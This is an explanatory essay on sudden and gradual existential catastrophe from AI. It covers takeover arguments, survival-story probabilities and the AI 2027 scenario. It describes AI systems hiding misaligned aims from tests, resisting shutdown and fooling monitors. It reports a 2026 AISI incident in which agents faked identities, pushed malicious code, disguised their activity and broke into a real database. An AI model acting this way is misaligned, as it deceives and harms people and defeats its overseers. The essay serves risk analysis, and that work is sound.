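# Sudden and Gradual Existential Catastrophe from AI, and How Each Could Be Avoided

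## What makes a catastrophe existential, sudden or avoidable

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that causes human extinction, or that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates, and advanced artificial intelligence is another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry about AI to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control.

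People who take the risk of existential catastrophe from AI seriously disagree about how it would unfold. Some expect a very capable AI system to escape human control and cause a catastrophe within days or months. Others expect AI to weaken institutions, or to displace people from them, over decades in which no single day looks decisive. How the catastrophe would unfold affects when people could still intervene and which interventions would work.

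*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early example of misalignment in *Existential Risks*, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round.

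### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A global risk is "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from the damage or cope with it, and "terminal" if the damage would annihilate humanity or cripple it for good. Only global, terminal risks are existential, so permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would count as endurable, because people could rebuild afterwards.

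In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the same idea in terms of potential and named three ways to lose it: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that keeps civilisation intact but leaves no way out. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, Ord described humanity's potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about, which extinction reduces to one.

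Permanent disempowerment is close to Ord's dystopia. People survive, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as one of three existential endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and distinguishes all three from recoverable catastrophes. The paper also puts gradual disempowerment on a separate probability branch, because it could happen without a civilisation-scale disaster. An estimate of the chance of an AI disaster could therefore leave it out.

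Why not simply say "extinction" and be done with it? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually in any case, so only a premature end could count, and that some futures with survivors would be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on lost value. In one of them, an existential catastrophe happens between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ if

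E(t₁) − E(t₂) > α × [E(t₁) − E(X)]

Here E(t₁) and E(t₂) are the expected value of the future at each time, given the objective chances at that time. E(X) is the value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly, and α is a large fraction. Greaves finds both 90% and 50% reasonable for α. If the future is worth 100 units at t₁, immediate extinction would leave zero, and α is 90%, then any change that leaves fewer than 10 units counts as an existential catastrophe. The formula doesn't limit the time between t₁ and t₂, so the loss could take an afternoon or fifty years.

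### Three meanings of "immediate"

Someone who calls a danger immediate may mean that it will begin soon, that it will move quickly once it begins, or that little time remains to prevent it. The *arrival date* is when the danger begins. The *speed of onset* is how quickly the catastrophe then unfolds. The *point of no return* is the last moment when people could still prevent the catastrophe.

Nuclear war and climate change show how far these can come apart. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord contrasts the small risk of a sudden nuclear catastrophe with the gradual, delayed process of climate change, in which some damage is certain and the main uncertainty is how much. Climate change has already begun, so it has the earlier arrival date and the slower onset. Its point of no return is also harder to see, since emissions can commit the world to damage that appears only decades later.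 (Whether either danger could end the species is another matter. A review of the evidence, *Extinction of the human species*, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and environmental degradation are as causes of extinction.)

Arguments about AI often treat claims about speed as claims about timing or probability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed views on AI risk, records one such argument: AI progress is gradual and domain-specific, with no visible path to sudden human-level AI, and therefore an existential catastrophe "is not imminent or credible". If the premise held, it would count against a rapid takeover, but it would not rule out a slow loss of control that had already started. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a fast takeover must be near, when one that lasts three days could still be thirty years away.

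With AI, the point of no return could come well before any visible harm. Suppose a company keeps a superintelligence in a secure laboratory and nobody knows how to align it. Rival companies will release similar systems within months, which is too soon for anyone to persuade them to stop. No AI holds any power yet and nobody has died, but the outcome may already be beyond anyone's control. The "point" is also a simplification if human influence declines over several years, because the chance of changing course then falls gradually from good to negligible.

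### Avoidable before, recoverable after

A catastrophe is *avoidable* if identifiable actors could greatly reduce its probability with steps open to them before the point of no return. Whether it is *recoverable* depends on what people can do after the damage. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, according to figures Ord gave in the Future of Life Institute interview. Medieval Europe had little means of avoiding it, but European civilisation did not collapse, and it recovered. Nobody would recover from an asteroid impact that ended the species, but Bostrom thought there would be a good chance of diverting a large asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if astronomers spotted it in time. An existential catastrophe is unrecoverable by definition, but it may still be avoidable.

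Urgency doesn't settle whether a catastrophe is avoidable either. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American patrol boats dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear weapon. The captain, Savitsky, thought the charges were real and ordered the crew to fire the weapon. The political officer consented. Ord said in the interview that the two officers' agreement would have been enough on the flotilla's other submarines. On this one, the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked Savitsky out of it. President Kennedy had promised full-scale retaliation for any nuclear attack on American forces and, as Greaves notes, put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The danger was immediate, yet one person with the authority to refuse averted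 it. The episode is poor evidence that such dangers are reliably avoidable, though, because so much depended on which submarine Arkhipov had boarded.

A slow danger gives people more time, but they may not use it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) attributes this partly to harm being hard to see, since it can develop through many separate uses and decisions without any single event that reveals the overall process. This has happened before on a smaller scale. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use the term "latent risk" for damage that many people cause without knowing it. Their example is asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised that it made people ill. People had also been burning more and more fossil fuels for many decades before they understood that this contributed to climate change.

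Greaves describes a case in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, expecting to win. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner core knows. The rest of humanity could keep hoping for as long as it exists, and that hope would be rational given the evidence it had. On Greaves's reading, the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover, and a later discovery of the truth would only inform people of it. These victims at least know that a takeover has occurred. If control passed to AI systems in small steps, each of them useful and popular, there might be no such event to notice, and people could miss the last chance to reverse course without realizing it.

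### A decisive moment or a long build-up

Kasirzadeh gives the most precise definitions of sudden and gradual AI catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk from superintelligence is that abrupt, large-scale events cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller AI-induced disruptions accumulate and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In Kasirzadeh's example of the second, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids causes the collapse of a world that manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have already made fragile.

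Neither hypothesis includes a date. Kasirzadeh draws the two paths on a time axis without units and notes that the timing is uncertain. Both paths end abruptly, but they differ in their causes. On the decisive path, a single misaligned superintelligence does damage that spreads through nearly every system society depends on. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each do limited damage, the effects compound, and the final shock may be modest. Blocking that shock would then delay the catastrophe only briefly, since the weakened society would still be exposed to the next one.

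Ord's definition leaves less room for the accumulative path. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, and adds that anything deserving the name of existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history". This is a choice about what the term covers, and it gives no reason to think that gradual, permanent losses are unlikely. It is also hard to reconcile with one of the outcomes Ord lists. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord said that humanity might become stuck in a dystopia "through economic or political systems", and such systems can become more restrictive slowly. The definition fits this outcome better if the decisive moment is the point of no return, however quickly the events around it unfold. But it still assumes that such a moment exists, and a steady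 decline may not contain one.

Bostrom described gradual existential catastrophe in 2002, well before this dispute. He distinguished "bangs", which are relatively sudden extinctions, from "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts irrevocably away from everything people value. Kasirzadeh adds a link between the slow path and harms that researchers usually classify as AI ethics, such as disinformation and mass surveillance. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses do not cover every case. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and the state, may involve no trigger and no collapse. Later writers have also used the labels differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies "decisive" to sudden failures among interacting AI systems whose vulnerability has built up beforehand, which is closer to what Kasirzadeh means by accumulative.

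### Prevention, response and resilience

Whether a catastrophe is avoidable depends on what stands in its way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide humanity's protection against extinction into three layers.

| Layer | When it works | What it has to achieve | Chance that the danger gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Before the damage starts | No catastrophe begins | c |
| Response | While the damage is spreading | The catastrophe stays short of global scale | g |
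| Resilience | After a global catastrophe | Some people survive and can rebuild | e |

To cause extinction, a danger has to get past prevention, response and resilience, so the probability of extinction is p = c × g × e. Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it gets past resilience after passing the other two. With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three would halve it.

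Response takes time, because people have to notice the damage, recognise what it is, agree on what to do and then do it. If the damage becomes global before they finish, the response layer gives almost no protection and g rises to nearly 100%. In the invented example, the chance of extinction goes up fivefold, to 0.5%, even though prevention and resilience are unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve, so money is better spent on the other two layers. For a catastrophe this fast, the point of no return comes at its onset or earlier.

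Whether a threat moves too fast to stop depends on who is responding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stress that new technology and better institutions can speed up the response as well as the threat. Plans and safeguards are also part of the response, but they help only if they are in place before the emergency. An automatic shutdown, for example, could act in seconds where a committee would need weeks.

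The worst case for this scheme may be one that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take from the AI literature, in which a system improves itself with unforeseen speed and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. The speed of improvement leaves little time to respond. Resilience is also weaker, because an adversary that intends to leave no survivors can anticipate where they will hide. Avoiding the catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on prevention. In 2020 they classed this danger as "unseen", since they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave in this way. Developers who proceed today have had ample warning, so the danger now fits the paper's definition of an accident risk, a harm that people foresee but do not intend.

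Slowness does not guarantee an effective response either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a spreading danger does more damage the longer people fail to recognise it, that falling trust makes cooperation harder, and that people may be bad at addressing problems that will not appear for generations. All three problems apply to the accumulative path, where loss of trust is one of the harms AI itself would cause.

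*No Place to Hide?* compared how well different regions would withstand hazards such as nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia did best overall, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. Refuges like these could help prevent extinction, the only outcome that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out to analyse, by keeping people alive through a disaster, but they would not return control to people who had permanently lost it.

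## Takeover by a superintelligent AI

In the best-known scenario of sudden catastrophe, a company builds a superintelligence with goals its developers never intended, and the system takes over the world and kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for this scenario in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's shorter version of the argument, concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

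The prediction depends on someone building the system, and the book gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting the future of AI to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of writing, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Other forecasts, such as AI 2027, give specific dates for a similar scenario.

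### From training to takeover

MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because computers usually pass human level at a task soon after they can do it at all. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat every human player within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times more computing power just by connecting more chips. A capable AI could also help redesign itself. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately. Progress could be slower in fields where each result takes months of laboratory work.

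Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until its output scores well, rather than by writing goals into its code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as grown rather than crafted. Very different goals can produce the same good score. Suppose a company trains a system to give answers that human raters approve of. The system might come to aim at honest answers, at approval, or at something else that happened to accompany approval during training. The raters could not tell which until the system became able to win approval by manipulating them.

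Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, and it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Those tastes served reproduction well until people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. By analogy, a superintelligence might have preferences that suited its training but lead to very different behaviour once it has new options.

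One weakness of the analogy is that developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it, whereas evolution could not inspect its products or plan ahead. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from their training text. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can know what people value without caring about it. The two sides disagree about how far good behaviour in training carries over to situations in which the system has much more power than it had in any test.

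A system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, not just disappointing, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Companies want AI that can complete long, difficult tasks, and a system that does this well must keep finding ways around obstacles. It cannot finish its work if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it places no value on its own survival. People could also build a rival superintelligence, and they occupy land and use energy that the system could put to other purposes. It could therefore kill people without any hostility towards them, as the machine does in Bostrom's example of the solar system turned into a calculating device.

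This argument shows that power is useful for most goals, but it leaves open whether training produces such goals, since developers do not pick goals at random. A system might care only about finishing today's task with few resources, or it might care about people just enough to leave them the Earth if that meant giving up little. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slight concern for people would be enough, because they expect that a powerful system could satisfy it better with something other than free and flourishing humans.

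A misaligned system that understood its situation would also have a reason to hide its aims. If it misbehaved while it was still weak, its developers would retrain it or shut it down, so it would do better to cooperate until it could take over. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that a system is aligned. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned, and an aligned model would pass the safety tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 17%. If a misaligned model would hide its aims well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 49%.

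Consistent deception is difficult, however. A system would have to keep it up through millions of conversations, under automated monitoring, while researchers examined its internal workings. Less capable systems would probably try it and fail first, which would give people a warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such warnings would be enough, because humanity gets no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as the frequent crashes of early rockets and aircraft. Developers of superintelligence have to work out their methods on systems too weak to take over, and those methods then have to succeed the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair, running a nuclear reactor in which a small error can grow very quickly, and defending a computer against an intelligent attacker, and they argue that alignment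 would combine all three difficulties.

This part of the argument depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one. If capabilities rise in small steps, developers can use each model to help check the next, and most mistakes would be small. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even then, a system that has been waiting for an opportunity would change its behaviour once it could win, so earlier tests would be poor evidence of what it would do.

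People who warn of such a takeover do not claim to know how the AI would win. Someone playing chess against a strong computer program can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with no factories, laboratories or armies, and would have to acquire them or persuade people to use theirs on its behalf.

### The last chance to prevent it

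On this account, it is too late to stop the AI by the time it visibly harms or kills anyone. The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its developer's control and gathers money, computers and human helpers before it does anything that people would recognise as an attack.

People could in principle still prevent a takeover while the AI ran only on computers they could find and switch off. But they would need a reason to do so, and an AI that hid its aims would not give them one. The last reliable opportunity to prevent a takeover is therefore when people decide whether to build the AI. Nobody can be certain in advance which decision that will be, because nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over.

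Response and resilience offer little protection here, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found for a hostile AI that improves too quickly to stop. MIRI still thinks "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. People with more confidence in monitoring and containment would put the point of no return later, when a system escapes control, which would give them a second way to avoid the catastrophe if the monitoring works.

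### Evidence from current models

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence of how current models behave when something prevents them from reaching a goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it ran the test 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

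In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

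Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They did so to complete the task, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a system that persistently pursues a goal. But the test conditions made deception more likely. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. No agent broke out of the test environment, and all pursued the goal AISI had given them.

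Mythos 5 had described its human targets as "personas", so it may have treated them as part of the simulation. Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

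With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to its summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples. In this experiment, knowing that an action was harmful did not stop the model from doing it, which fits the claim that an AI can understand human values without acting on them. The result also counts against the stronger claim that the model was determined to attack, since an instruction in its summary was enough to stop it in 22 of 25 samples.

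Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven compared, that frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. If so, its better results are weaker evidence that it would behave better outside tests. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often. In a separate simulated evaluation in September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

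Anthropic has investigated four other incidents, in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity exercises because of a configuration error. In one, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to set up an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It later found a free email service, published a malicious software package and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a real company's database. This is a small example of a system acquiring resources because they help with its task. In these four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. However, its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

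These incidents support the claims that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour and that agents will sometimes deceive people to reach a goal. They are not evidence that a current model has a long-term plan of its own. They also cannot be used to test the claim that there is no second attempt, because in each case people discovered what had happened and could change the models and tests.

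Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses whether current models could cause a catastrophe. Its argument about misalignment includes the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

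In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

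The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They judged the models of July 2026, so their rating is weak evidence about whether a later system would take over. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak systems to be unable to cause a catastrophe, so the low rating does not count against their argument. But the main source of reassurance will disappear as models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve as well.

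There are signs that this is already happening. One limitation Anthropic listed for its own assessment was that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR used much wider access to Anthropic's data to examine the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

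### Whether an AI could kill everyone

A hostile superintelligence would need a physical means of causing extinction. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied three possible means in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025): nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). Vermeer's Scientific American article about the results, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI.

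The RAND researchers concluded that extinction caused by AI is possible but would be extremely difficult to bring about. They considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they think AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

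In RAND's analysis, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective and controlled physical systems that could bring it about. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep itself running after the people who maintained its power supply and hardware had died. Governments and companies could try to prevent each of these conditions, for example by keeping nuclear weapons out of AI control.

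Extinction is also much harder to bring about than mass death. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive, some of them in isolated places. To kill the survivors, an attacker would have to find them or make their surroundings uninhabitable, which RAND's researchers expected to take a long time. Malicious geoengineering would also be slow, because the climate takes years to respond, and its scale would make it hard to hide. People would therefore have a chance to notice the threat and act against it.

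The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of such risks, objected that an AI would not need to hurry, because once people had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. Historical genocides show that a group with firm control over a population can kill it with simple technology. On this view, the loss of control is the decisive event, and the extra years before extinction give people no real opportunity to prevent it.

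RAND's findings and this objection are more compatible than they seem, because RAND considered attacks on a world in which people can still respond. Its findings are good evidence against the idea that an AI could easily kill everyone within days, and they make accidental extinction look unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to gain control before or during the attack, which would prevent people from responding. An AI that still needed people to run power stations might keep them alive until robots could replace them. This would delay extinction without returning control to people, and permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if extinction never followed.

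The RAND study, like any study of its kind, is also limited to methods that people have thought of. A superintelligence might find others, which is a reason for caution but does not show that an easier method exists.

### Survival stories

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to accept a series of claims. A sceptic can consider each one likely and still doubt the conclusion. If there are four claims and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start instead from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then ask what could happen to make one of them false.

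"AI Survival Stories" identifies four "survival stories". Each percentage in the table is an invented estimate of the chance that a story comes true if the stories above it fail.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough | 50% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make it powerful enough | 50% | 10% |
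| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 50% | 10% |
| **Chance that all four fail** | | **6.25%** | **about 66%** |

One success is enough in this model, so humanity is destroyed only if every story fails. If t, c, a and o are the chances of the four successes in the order of the table, the probability of destruction is

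P = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

For the optimist, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. For the pessimist, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If all four stories were equally likely to succeed, each would need a 68% chance of success to bring the risk down to 1%. High confidence in one story can lower the estimated risk about as much as moderate confidence in all four. If the pessimist raised the chance of alignment to 90% and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to about 7%.

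Yudkowsky and Soares would put three of the chances close to zero and hope for a ban. With a 20% chance of a ban and 1% for each of the others, the risk is about 78%. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is therefore about whether alignment or oversight would work if nobody stopped the research.

Each probability should be conditional on the earlier failures. If AI has no technical ceiling and governments have failed to ban it, companies may be racing each other and have less time for safety work, so someone who would normally give alignment a 50% chance should perhaps give it less. Oversight is also demanding because it has to keep working. If it had a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of a century without such a failure would be only about 37%.

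*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, who: a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. With unintended killing, that makes five pathways, and people must block all five to survive. If each had an independent 95% chance of being blocked, the chance of blocking all five would be about 77%. Aligning an AI with its users' intentions would stop it from taking over on its own initiative, but a state or an individual could still use it to kill.

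In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds another gap in their model. They assume that the danger is over once one survival story comes true. That may be right for what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which centralised control over some destructive power makes an abrupt catastrophe possible, but not for accumulative risk, in which many AI systems gradually weaken society. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies and governments could keep building existing systems into finance, politics and the armed forces, which could make society more fragile.

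Accumulated damage can raise the estimated risk substantially. Suppose the optimist's technical plateau, which has a 50% chance of happening, still leaves a 10% chance of eventual collapse from such damage. This adds five percentage points to the original 6.25%, for a total of 11.25%, without counting the damage that could follow a ban or successful alignment. Vredenburgh also thinks the definition of an existential threat should cover a world in which people survive with very low wellbeing, for example because AI systems have taken most of the resources.

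Accumulative risk also makes one of the survival stories less likely, the one in which a serious accident leads to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think such an accident is more likely to bring about a ban than careful reflection is, but a weakening system can absorb shocks for years without giving any warning. Banks ran down their cash reserves for decades before the financial crisis of 2008. Because a bank in difficulty could borrow from others, few failed, and so little prompted stricter rules. Vredenburgh recommends regular tests of how well social systems would withstand shocks from AI, similar to the stress tests that central banks introduced after the crisis.

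Careful reflection may not lead to a ban either. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that which policies this rules out depends on how many decisions they consider together. If each of a thousand new AI systems carried an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who looked at them one at a time might approve every one, even though the total risk would be about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess such risks separately or together, and given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh doubts that they will assess them together.

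The remaining hope is that an accident will persuade people to act in time. The July incident was a small one, and AISI responded with tighter network controls and better monitoring. It would probably take a much worse accident to bring about a ban. A regulator could leave safety rules weak to let such an accident happen, but Vredenburgh objects that this may wrongly use the victims as a means to protect others. Without such a plan, survival would depend on whether an accident serious enough to bring about a ban happened before one that nobody could recover from.

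## The AI 2027 forecast and the pace of AI progress since

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when a superintelligence might arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story with a date for each step, from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Forecasters call the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence a *takeoff*, and *AI 2027* is the best-known detailed account of a fast one.

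AI 2027 was a scenario, and not all of its authors thought it the most likely future. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail. The detail makes the forecast easier to check but less likely to come true exactly as written. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, the date by which he thought the main events were as likely as not to have happened. According to a later post by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the story has it in March 2027.

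### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, decides to build AI that is especially good at AI research. Each model helps develop the next. The table shows how much faster the company finds better methods than it would with human researchers alone.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's newest model | Speed of progress in methods |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which does much of the routine coding | 1.5 times |
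| January 2027 | Agent-2, which never stops training | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |
| End of 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligence | Faster still |

In the AI 2027 scenario, research speeds up much less than the labour supply grows. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research progress is only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research and the company still has to wait for experiments to finish.

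People could change the course of the story at several points. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain could have protected better. From then on, American officials fear that any delay will let China catch up. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been deceiving them. A memo about the evidence leaks to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

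In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. The company and the government gradually give Agent-5 more authority because its advice is so good. The United States and China both build vast numbers of robot factories. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The company still builds a superintelligence in 2028, but this one obeys its overseers, which gives a handful of people enormous power.

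In the race ending, only the growth in AI capabilities is sudden. Superintelligence arrives about nine months after the superhuman programmer, but the final attack comes about two and a half years after that. The point of no return comes in late 2027 or soon afterwards, when the committee could still switch Agent-4 off but chooses to continue. The single vote is partly a storytelling device, and a real company might make the same choice through dozens of smaller decisions about what to automate. The slowdown ending depends on people catching a deceptive model in time, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they may fail to do.

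### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

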